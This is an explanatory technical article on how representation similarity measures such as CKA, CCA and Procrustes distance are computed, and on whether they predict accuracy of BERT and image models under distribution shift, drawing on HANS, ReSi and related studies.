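# Representation similarity as a sign of model reliability under distribution shift

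## What representation similarity is and how it is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, which is the layer's representation of the input. The lists for n inputs form a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Representation similarity is a number that measures how alike two such matrices are when both come from the same inputs in the same order. The matrices may come from two networks or from two layers of one network.

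Researchers choose which layer to compare and how to turn its output into a list of numbers. Comparisons of classifiers often use the last hidden layer, whose output goes directly into the final classification step. Many image networks average their activations over all positions in the image before that step. A language model produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of one), so researchers either use the vector of one chosen token or average the vectors of all tokens. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, uses both approaches.

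Much of the early interest in similarity scores came from people who wanted to understand networks, for instance whether two networks that start from different random weights learn the same thing. That work led to the more practical question of whether agreement between representations indicates how accurate a model will be on data unlike its training data.

Measuring accuracy, the share of inputs that a model labels correctly, requires correct labels. Developers have labels for their own test set, which is usually "in-distribution", meaning that it comes from the same source as the training data. After a distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data, labels are often missing. Suppose a hospital adopts a chest X-ray classifier that was trained at another hospital, where the scanner was a different make and the patients were younger. The adopting hospital's images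 are out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model. It has thousands of them, but a confirmed diagnosis takes a radiologist's time or comes months later, if at all. The hospital would therefore like a proxy, a quantity that rises and falls with accuracy and that it can compute from only the unlabelled images and the model, or perhaps several candidate models. Representation similarity needs no labels, but whether it follows accuracy is an empirical question.

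### Four uses of the same formulas

Researchers use similarity for four different purposes, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

One use of representation similarity is to compare two models. Each pair gets one score, and the claim to test is that models with similar representations have similar accuracy after the distribution shift. Even if the claim holds, the score doesn't show how accurate the models are, since both could be good or both could be bad. It is most useful when the performance of one model is already known.

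A more ambitious use of similarity is to rank a whole pool of models by each model's average similarity to the others, in the hope that the models with the highest averages are the most accurate. This requires the extra assumption that accurate models resemble each other more than inaccurate models do. The assumption is plausible if models go wrong in many unrelated ways, but it fails if most of the pool has the same fault.

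Similarity can also be scored for a single input. With both models fixed, the score is high if they place the input near the same other inputs. A hospital could use such scores to decide which X-rays to send to a person, which it could not do with one score for the whole dataset.

The last purpose is to compare one model's representations of two datasets, such as X-rays from the old hospital and the new one. The standard formulas do not apply directly here. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines every measure for two representations of the same inputs, so that row i of both matrices corresponds to the same input. Two separate sets of X-rays have no such pairing. One can create a pairing by using a clean and a corrupted version of each image, or compare quantities that don't need one, such as the covariances between neurons, since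 the neurons are the same for both datasets.

### Which differences count

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their outgoing weights does not change what the network computes, so it should not change a similarity measure's value either. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying it to one of the matrices does not change the measure's value. A measure cannot detect differences that come only from transformations it is invariant to, so the choice of invariances largely determines which differences it can detect.

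The important transformations form a hierarchy. Reorderings of neurons are a special case of orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections), which preserve all distances and angles between inputs. Orthogonal transformations are a special case of invertible linear maps, which can also stretch some directions and squeeze others. Uniform rescaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number.

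Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should be invariant to all invertible linear maps, because the next layer of the network could undo any such map, as Klabunde and colleagues recount in their survey. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) raised two objections in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The first is a theorem that a measure with this invariance gives the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With a wide layer and a modest dataset, the measure therefore cannot distinguish between such representations. The second is that the measure ignores stretching, and so misses a regularity in how networks train. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks with different random starts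 develop similar high-variance directions. They recommended invariance only to rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

### The measures

X and Y are the two matrices, with n rows each and p₁ and p₂ columns respectively. Each column has its mean subtracted. ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed. For each model one computes the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. An entry is large when the model represents the two inputs by long vectors that point in similar directions. One then multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds everything up, and divides by a factor that makes the result 1 for identical tables. The sum equals ‖YᵀX‖², which gives the compact form

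CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. The numerator divided by (n − 1)² is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and CKA is its normalised version. Other ways of filling the tables exist, but the linear one is the usual choice.

A second way of writing CKA shows what dominates it. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal directions of the two representations, as unit vectors with one entry per input, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be n times the variances along them. Then

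CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

Each match between directions counts in proportion to the product of their variances, so a feature with a tenth of another's variance has about a hundredth of its influence. Kornblith and colleagues compared the last pooled layers of two ten-class image classifiers and found a shared subspace of roughly ten dimensions, spanned mostly by the directions of highest variance.

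Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives every direction the same weight. It searches for the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly over the inputs; their correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the one already found, and so on:

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yzᵢ), with each new pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

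With p the smaller of the two widths, mean CCA is (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, and some researchers average the squares instead. Mean CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map. It follows that a direction which carries almost nothing but noise counts as much as the main one, and two variants try to repair this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to the principal components that explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and then applies ordinary CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but takes a weighted average,

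PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ,

where αᵢ is the sum of the absolute inner products between the i-th canonical variable Xwᵢ, scaled to unit length, and the columns of X. Since the weights come from X alone, exchanging the two models can change the result.

Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on ten small convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for mean CCA, 11.1% for PWCCA, and at best 15.1% for SVCCA. This result did much to make CKA the default, but its large advantage did not carry over to Transformers, the architecture of current language models. There, all the measures did reasonably well, and mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points in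 the layer where the researchers read off the activations. Finding the matching layer also doesn't show that a measure can predict accuracy.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a more geometrical route. It rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and what remains is the distance:

d(X, Y)² = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(XᵀY).

Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and nuc is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the two layers differ in width, one pads the narrower matrix with zeros. Low values mean high similarity. Researchers commonly divide each matrix by its norm first, so that d² lies between 0 and 2 and overall scale has no effect. Klabunde and colleagues included the measure with and without this normalization in the *ReSi* benchmark, and the two versions differed substantially in which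 properties of the models they captured.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. For each model, RSA computes a table of distances between all pairs of n inputs. It then lists the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal and correlates the two models' lists. The original version bases the distances on the correlation between two inputs' activation vectors and compares the lists with a rank correlation. Sources differ on whether RSA is invariant to rotation. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes it as invariant, while the survey by Klabunde and colleagues marks the standard version as not invariant. Whether it is invariant depends on the distance used. Rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it can change the correlation between two activation vectors, because correlation subtracts each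 vector's mean over the neurons and a rotation can change that mean.

Neighbour overlap is local. For each input i one lists its k nearest neighbours among the other inputs, once in X and once in Y, and counts how many appear on both lists. The simplest score is that count divided by k. The more common Jaccard form divides by the number of inputs on either list:

Jaccard(i) = |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / |N_X(i) ∪ N_Y(i)|.

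If 5 of an input's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the simple share is 0.5 and the Jaccard score is 5/15, or 0.33. The *ReSi* benchmark uses k = 10 and defines nearness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Averaging over all inputs gives a score for the pair of models. Because each input also has its own score, this measure is the natural choice for judging single inputs.

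Local and global measures can disagree sharply. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, moved two clouds of points apart without changing the arrangement of points within either. CKA with a Gaussian kernel instead of the plain inner product was low and fell further as the gap grew, while variants restricted to nearest neighbours settled at a higher value. Whether moving a whole cloud should count as a change depends on what the next layer does with it.

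The table lists the invariances of each measure. Procrustes distance is invariant to rescaling only if one normalises the matrices, and SVCCA is invariant to a linear map only if its dimensionality reduction keeps the same subspace.

| Measure | Value for a perfect match | Rotation and reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 1 | yes | yes | no |
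| Mean CCA | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | 1 | yes | yes | sometimes |
| PWCCA | 1 | no | yes | no |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0 | yes | if normalised | no |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, correlation distance | 1 | no | yes | no |
| Neighbour overlap, cosine | 1 | yes | yes | no |

Similarity measures seem to distinguish models less well when they allow more freedom to transform one representation into the other. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models from six families and calculated how much more similar models were within a family than between families, in units of the similarities' spread. The gap was 3.95 for RSA, 3.03 for Procrustes alignment and 2.02 for a measure that allows any linear map from one model to the other. They acknowledge that this test relies on the intuition that models of one family should cluster. In the broader set of tests in *ReSi*,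 some of which involve the models' behaviour, no measure was best across graph, language and image models.

### Few inputs and many dimensions

CKA overestimates similarity when there are few inputs and many neurons. Even two matrices of independent random numbers, whose similarity should be zero, then have a CKA close to 1.

The diagonal entries in the tables of inner products cause this. Each is the product of an input's vector with itself, so it is always positive. If the vectors contain standard normal random numbers for p neurons, each diagonal entry is about p, while the entries off the diagonal scatter around zero with a typical size of √p. The squares of the n diagonal entries add up to about np², and the squares of the other entries add up to about n²p. When p is much larger than n, the diagonal sum is much larger, so both tables look like a multiple of the identity matrix and match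 regardless of what the models compute.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices from earlier work in statistics, which one can rearrange as

CKA ≈ √(p₁/(p₁ + n + 1)) · √(p₂/(p₂ + n + 1)).

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated random representations of 512 neurons each would score about 0.34, and two of 2,048 neurons about 0.67. With 10,000 inputs, the scores drop to 0.05 and 0.17. The inflation is usually milder for real representations, because they concentrate their variance in fewer directions than random numbers do. But it grows with width, so ranking models of different widths by their closeness to a pool may favor the wide ones for reasons unrelated to what they learned.

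Murphy and colleagues checked the effect by comparing a fixed 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns. They then compared two image networks with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. As a control, they shuffled the scans so that each picture was paired with the brain response to a different picture. Ordinary CKA between the networks and the scans was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one.

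The remedy is an unbiased estimator of HSIC. One sets the diagonal of each table of inner products to zero and then centres the remaining entries with slightly altered divisors. For a table with entries aᵢⱼ, row sums aᵢ₊, column sums a₊ⱼ and total a₊₊, the corrected entries are

ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − aᵢ₊/(n − 2) − a₊ⱼ/(n − 2) + a₊₊/((n − 1)(n − 2)) for i ≠ j, and ãᵢᵢ = 0.

Doing the same to the other model's table gives entries b̃ᵢⱼ, and the debiased CKA is

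Σ ãᵢⱼb̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σ ãᵢⱼ² · Σ b̃ᵢⱼ²).

The corrected estimate ranges from −1 to 1, because an estimate that averages zero for unrelated representations must sometimes fall below zero. In tests by Murphy and colleagues, it stayed at zero for random and shuffled data and was small but positive for brain scans in the correct order. Kornblith and colleagues had already added the correction to an updated version of their paper, but the uncorrected form persists. Islam and colleagues call simple centring the most widely used in practice. In their experiments, CKA kept rising with the number of dimensions even when the points in the two clouds no longer corresponded.

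CCA has the same problem when there are too few inputs. For unrelated random matrices, the mean squared canonical correlation is roughly the larger width divided by the number of inputs, n. Once both layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, every correlation is 1.

### Rank correlation

Researchers test whether similarity works as a proxy for accuracy by computing both on labeled data and checking whether they correlate. They mostly use rank correlation, since nobody expects a CKA of 0.8 to correspond to any particular accuracy.

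Spearman's rank correlation replaces every value by its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of cases and d is the difference between a case's two ranks. Suppose five models have OOD accuracies of 60, 62, 70, 75 and 90%, and average similarities to the rest of a pool of 0.81, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.91. The two rankings differ only in that the two weakest models are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Without ties, Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs of cases in the same order on both lists minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here nine of the ten pairs are in the same order, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

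A rank correlation of 1 shows only that the order is right. The differences in similarity may still be too small to measure reliably on a new dataset, and even the best model in the pool may be useless. When the cases are pairs of models, the values are also not independent. Ten models make 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so a significance test that treats the 45 values as independent will overstate the significance of the result.

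### An example with two features

A simple example shows how the measures relate to accuracy. Two models classify photographs as cows or camels. Both represent the picture's brightness, which has variance 10 and is irrelevant to the label. Model A also represents the animal's shape, which determines the label. Model B represents the background (grass or sand) instead of shape. Background is a shortcut feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Shape and background each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, so they have variance 1. Neither correlates with brightness, and their correlation with each other is r. Both models ignore brightness when predicting, so A is always right and B is right with probability (1 + r)/2.

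With brightness in the first column and the added feature in the second, XᵀX/n and YᵀY/n are both diagonal matrices with entries 10 and 1, and XᵀY/n is diagonal with entries 10 and r. The measures follow directly:

- CKA is (10² + r²)/(10² + 1²) = (100 + r²)/101.
- The canonical correlations are 1 and |r|, so mean CCA is (1 + |r|)/2.
- PWCCA weights these correlations by √10 and 1, which gives (√10 + |r|)/(√10 + 1).
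- Each matrix has a squared norm of 11n, so after normalisation the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2(10 + |r|)/11.

In the training data, r is 0.9, which means 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The other two rows of the table are possible shifts.

| r | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | CKA | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Squared Procrustes distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
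| 0.9 | 100% | 95% | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.990 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| −0.9 | 100% | 5% | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

When the background becomes independent of the animal, B's accuracy falls to chance. Mean CCA falls by almost half and the Procrustes distance grows tenfold, but CKA changes by only 0.008, which would be easy to miss in a small sample. CKA changes so little because it weights features by their variance, and brightness accounts for 91% of the total. If brightness also had a variance of 1, CKA would have fallen from 0.905 to 0.5. SVCCA depends on the share of variance it is set to keep. At the usual 99% it keeps both features and equals mean CCA, but at 90% it keeps only brightness and is 1 throughout.

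The shift to r = −0.9 is worse because B is wrong 95% of the time, with cows now mostly on sand, yet every measure is back at its training value. A larger sample or better estimator would not help. A background that correlates with shape at −0.9 is statistically the old background with its sign reversed, and reversing the sign of one neuron is a reflection, which leaves these measures unchanged. Neighbour overlap and RSA with Euclidean distances are also invariant to reflections, so they would return to their training values too.

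The usual argument for these invariances is that the next layer could adapt to a rotated or reflected input. It can do so during training, but the classifier's weights stay fixed after a shift, so the sign then matters a great deal. Outputs can be compared directly because "cow" means the same thing in both models. A and B give the same answer to 95% of the photographs before the shift and to 5% after it. Klabunde and colleagues consider representational measures unsuitable for comparing outputs, because a measure that is invariant to reordering would treat two models as equivalent even if they assigned full probability to different classes.

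If both models represent the background and not the shape, X and Y are the same matrix. CKA and all the CCA scores are then 1, the Procrustes distance is 0, and every input has the same neighbours in both models. The models also make the same prediction for every photograph, but at r = −0.9 those predictions are right only 5% of the time.

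## Language models that differ only in their random seed

Real networks can differ as the cow and camel models do, even when they are trained on the same data with the same settings. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed this in 2020 with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then learns one task from labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times and changed only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The seed affects the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

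The models' task came from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a dataset of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 models had similar accuracy on new MNLI pairs.

In MNLI, however, when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the premise usually entails it, so a model can score well by answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had built another dataset, HANS, to catch models that use such shortcuts. In one subset of HANS, the hypothesis contains only words from the premise but does not follow from it. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "the judge thanked the lawyer". A model that relies on word overlap gets every such pair wrong. The accuracy of the 100 models on this subset ranged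 from 0 to nearly 60%.

A developer could not use MNLI scores to decide which of these models to trust with such sentences. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) examined whether the models' representations could help. It was the first systematic test of similarity measures against how models behave, including their accuracy after a distribution shift.

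### Distance from the most accurate model

Ding and colleagues computed all representations on ordinary MNLI sentences, so the HANS sentences played no part in the similarity scores. For each layer, they then took four steps:

1. They chose as the reference the model with the highest accuracy on the HANS subset.
2. They computed the distance between the reference's representation and every other model's. For CKA and PWCCA, the distance is 1 minus the similarity.
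3. They computed the gap in HANS accuracy between the reference and every other model.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

The reference is the best model, so a correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by distance from it also ranks them by accuracy. Averaged over BERT's 12 layers, Spearman's correlation was 0.551 for Procrustes distance, 0.462 for CKA and 0.568 for PWCCA.

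Kendall's correlation was 0.398 for Procrustes, 0.329 for CKA and 0.412 for PWCCA. This means that, of two models picked at random, the one closer to the reference is also the more accurate one about 70%, 66% and 71% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

CKA's results depended heavily on the layer. It reached 0.658 at layer 7, slightly more than the other two measures, but only 0.192 at layer 12, the last layer, where PWCCA still reached 0.574. When Ding and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 models to check the ranking of the measures, Procrustes reliably beat CKA only in layers 8 to 12.

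They also set up harder tests. They fine-tuned ten copies of a smaller BERT, each pretrained with a different seed, on MNLI with ten different seeds each, for another 100 models. They measured OOD accuracy on two sets of sentence pairs that Naik and colleagues created in 2018. The antonymy test replaces a word with its opposite, so that the second sentence contradicts the first, and the numerical test requires reasoning about quantities. For images, they trained 100 small classifiers (ResNet-14 networks) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10C, which contains the same kind of photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

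The table gives Spearman's correlation for these tests and for several without distribution shift. The tests without shift use the accuracy of a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. In those tests, the representations differ because they come from different layers or because the researchers deleted parts of them.

| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
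| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe: sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted parts | Probe: sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS subset | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
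| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Antonymy test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Numerical test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed and layer, images | Probe: 100 classes of objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Training seed and layer, images | Probe: house numbers (SVHN) | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Training seed, images | CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

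The image representations had more dimensions than there were inputs, so Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for them. Their summary table lists 0.041 for CKA on CIFAR-10C, but going by their appendix, that number is the Kendall correlation for Procrustes distance.

The measures followed accuracy closely when the language representations differed a lot, as those from layers 1 and 12 of a network do, but poorly when the models differed only in their random seed. Someone choosing among similar candidates faces the second case. The results on HANS fell in between, and HANS was also the shift with the widest range of accuracies.

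Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on the harder tests. OOD accuracy varied less on these tests than on HANS, and it may be hard to account for differences from pretraining and fine-tuning at the same time. These reasons apply only partly to the image classifiers, which have a single stage of training and whose accuracy on images with altered contrast still ranged from roughly 40% to 65%. The correlation for that corruption was negative (−0.225 for Procrustes and −0.145 for CKA), so models closer to the best one tended to be slightly less accurate.

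### Deleting most of a representation

The deletion test shows how much information a representation can lose before a measure detects the loss. Ding and colleagues split the representation in a 768-neuron layer of a pretrained BERT into its 768 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They deleted components, starting with the smallest. At each stage they measured the distance between the remaining representation and the original, and trained a probe on what remained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once this distance exceeded the distance between two BERTs with different pretraining seeds.

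In BERT's last layer, CKA did not reach this threshold until 97% of the 768 components had been removed. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance reached the threshold after about 85% of the components had been removed, when accuracy was 70%. PWCCA reached it after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

PWCCA looks best here, but it also responds strongly to differences that may not matter. When Ding and colleagues compared BERTs with different pretraining seeds, PWCCA measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two networks than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA could distinguish the other network's seventh layer from the fourth or tenth layer of the same network. Ding and colleagues first treated PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed as a flaw, but they qualified that view after the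 HANS results, because some differences between seeds clearly affect what a model can do.

They explain the contrast between the measures with singular values, which describe how far a representation extends in each principal direction. The square of a singular value is proportional to the variance in that direction. Suppose two representations have the same principal directions and differ only in their singular values, sᵢ for one and tᵢ for the other. Then

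squared Procrustes distance = Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)²,

so a difference in any direction counts. The CCA measures all equal 1 as long as no singular value is zero, and Ding and colleagues suspect that this is why they react so strongly to the noise that a new seed adds in unimportant directions. CKA, with its weighting by variance, depends almost entirely on the largest singular values.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. In it, 8 of the 768 components have a singular value of 20 and the other 760 have a singular value of 1. Together, the 760 small components carry 19% of the variance. After all of them are deleted, the CKA between the original and the remainder is still 0.9997, but the squared Procrustes distance, after normalisation, rises from 0 to 0.20 on a scale that ends at 2.

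The HANS results fit this explanation. Mean CCA, which weights all directions equally, had an average correlation of 0.58 over the 12 layers, slightly above PWCCA and well above CKA. This suggests that models that do well on HANS differ from those that do badly partly in directions with little variance.

### Choosing the reference takes labels

Because the representations came from MNLI sentences, Ding and colleagues conclude that similarity measures can detect OOD differences without access to OOD data. This is partly right. The 100 models had similar MNLI accuracy, but their representations of MNLI sentences contained some information about how well they would do on HANS, beyond what their accuracy showed.

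The procedure used labeled OOD data, because finding the reference model requires measuring the HANS accuracy of all 100 models. Those accuracies are what the distances are supposed to predict, so anyone who can identify the reference already knows them. The same is true of the antonymy test, the numerical test and CIFAR-10C, since the reference was always the model with the highest accuracy on that test.

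A good reference is sometimes available anyway. Suppose a neighbouring hospital has tested an X-ray classifier on similar patients and found it accurate, but cannot share its labelled images. The adopting hospital could prefer candidates that represent its own X-rays much as that classifier does. The correlations on HANS are a best case for this strategy, because the reference was the best of 100 models. If the reference were only average, some models at a given distance would be more accurate than it and others less accurate, and the distance would not show which.

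An inaccurate reference model could be even less useful. Ding and colleagues point out that such a model may be far from the accurate models and even further from other inaccurate models that make different mistakes. They therefore recommend using the most accurate model as the reference.

Ranking the models by their average similarity to the rest of the pool would need no reference. On HANS, however, this ranking might well favour the wrong models, because those with an accuracy near 0% appear to rely on the same shortcut. Ding and colleagues did not test this ranking.

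### Accuracy gaps and differences in output

The *ReSi* benchmark includes two tests that need no reference model. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models for each combination of architecture and dataset, differing only in their seeds, and compared all 45 pairs at the last hidden layer. They then correlated each pair's similarity with how closely the two models' performance matched, so a positive correlation means that more similar models perform more alike. One test used the gap in accuracy. The other compared outputs on individual inputs, using the share of inputs on which the two models chose different labels and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. Both tests used ordinary test data, without a distribution shift.

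The results for BERT on film reviews show that the two tests can give very different answers:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy gap | Correlation with output difference (Jensen-Shannon) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Most of the measures indicated to some extent whether two models would give similar outputs, but they were poor indicators of the gap in accuracy. This can happen because two models can disagree on many inputs and still have the same accuracy if each is right where the other is wrong. The gaps are also small when only the seed differs. The film-review data contain 872 validation sentences, so a gap of one percentage point is a difference of fewer than nine sentences.

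Across all six tests in the benchmark, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language models, although it had been the weakest of the three main measures on HANS. Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had found the most consistent, ranked in the top half but did not stand out.

Another *ReSi* test is closer to the problem that HANS exposes. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial shortcut feature to the training data and varied how often it indicated the correct label. They trained five models at each level, computed their representations on test data in which the feature was random, and checked whether models from the same level were more similar to each other than to models from other levels. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if similarity separates the levels perfectly.

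CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap all scored 1.00 for ResNet18 image classifiers, but only 0.38, 0.43 and 0.64 for BERT. So reliance on a shortcut was obvious in the last layer of the image networks but hard to see in BERT's last layer, where CKA also did worst on HANS.

### Comparing several layers at once

If the useful information sits in different layers for different models, a measure that combines layers might do better. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, May 2026) proposes such a measure. For each layer, it takes the table of similarities between inputs, then shifts and rescales it so that no entry is negative and each row adds up to 1. Each row can then give the probabilities of moving from one input to another, and the whole table describes a random walk over the inputs.

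They then multiply the tables of successive layers. In the product of two tables, the entry for inputs i and j is large if some input k is close to i in one layer and close to j in the other. This is meant to strengthen similarities that persist through the network and weaken those that appear in only one layer. They compare the products of two networks with the usual CKA formula and call the result AD-CKA, after alternating diffusion, the technique the multiplication step comes from. With only one layer, AD-CKA reduces to ordinary CKA. They use at most eight layers, because with too many the product approaches a table of equal entries and no longer shows which inputs are similar.

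On the harder language tests from 2021, AD-CKA reached a rank correlation of 0.41 for antonymy and 0.20 for numbers, compared with at most 0.24 and 0.12 for the older measures. Khandait and Gerken label these values as Kendall's correlation, but the older measures' values match the Spearman correlations that Ding and colleagues reported, so the labels are probably swapped. In a pair of models, the one closer to the reference would be more accurate about 65% of the time for antonymy and 57% for numbers.

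The comparison somewhat favors AD-CKA, because the older figures are averages over eight layers, including bad ones. At their best layers, PWCCA reached 0.346 for antonymy, and CKA reached 0.260 for numbers, which is higher than AD-CKA's result. But finding the best layer requires labels, and AD-CKA doesn't require that choice here because it uses all eight. The other problem remains, since Khandait and Gerken also used the model with the highest OOD accuracy as the reference.

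They also ran AD-CKA on *ReSi*. The table compares it with ordinary CKA for BERT, its smaller variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, a newer language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The output difference is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy gap: CKA | Accuracy gap: AD-CKA | Output difference: CKA | Output difference: AD-CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, film reviews | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
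| ALBERT, film reviews | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| SmolLM2, film reviews | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.18 | −0.09 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.31 |

For BERT and SmolLM2 on film reviews, AD-CKA had the highest correlation with the accuracy gap of any measure in the benchmark. A variant built on distance correlation, which is closely related to CKA, had a correlation of 0.74 with SmolLM2's output differences. But AD-CKA was worse than ordinary CKA for ALBERT, and worse for all three models on MNLI. On MNLI, no measure's correlation with the accuracy gap exceeded 0.32 for any of the three models.

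The image models were no more consistent. Across seven architectures trained on 100 classes of photographs, the correlation with the accuracy gap ranged from −0.26 to 0.36 for CKA and from −0.26 to 0.27 for AD-CKA. Part of this scatter must be chance, since each set of 45 pairs comes from only ten models.

On the shortcut test, AD-CKA separated the groups of BERT models almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 compared with 0.38 for CKA. This would be an important result for the problem that HANS exposes, but there is reason for caution because Khandait and Gerken also report 1.00 for a measure that gives two thirds of its weight to ordinary distance correlation, which scored 0.39 on its own in *ReSi*. The remaining third may explain the higher score, but so may a difference in how the two research teams ran the test.

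The choice of layers is another reason to doubt the best *ReSi* figures. Khandait and Gerken used layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT for the accuracy gap but only layers 11 and 12 for the output difference, and they chose layers separately for the other architectures. They describe the widely spaced layers as the most effective for accuracy in language models, which suggests that they compared several selections on the benchmark itself. If they did, the reported correlations are probably higher than the method would achieve on new models.

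## Image models that grow more alike as they improve

Most of the models in the last section shared an architecture and training data, which limited how much they could differ. Agreement between models with different architectures, data and training methods could be stronger evidence of reliability, because they have fewer other reasons to be similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known argument for this view. It argues that neural networks converge on the same statistical model of reality as they improve, even when their training data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and a good network recovers what casts them. If the hypothesis is right, agreement between capable models is evidence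 that they represent something real, which should still be useful after a distribution shift.

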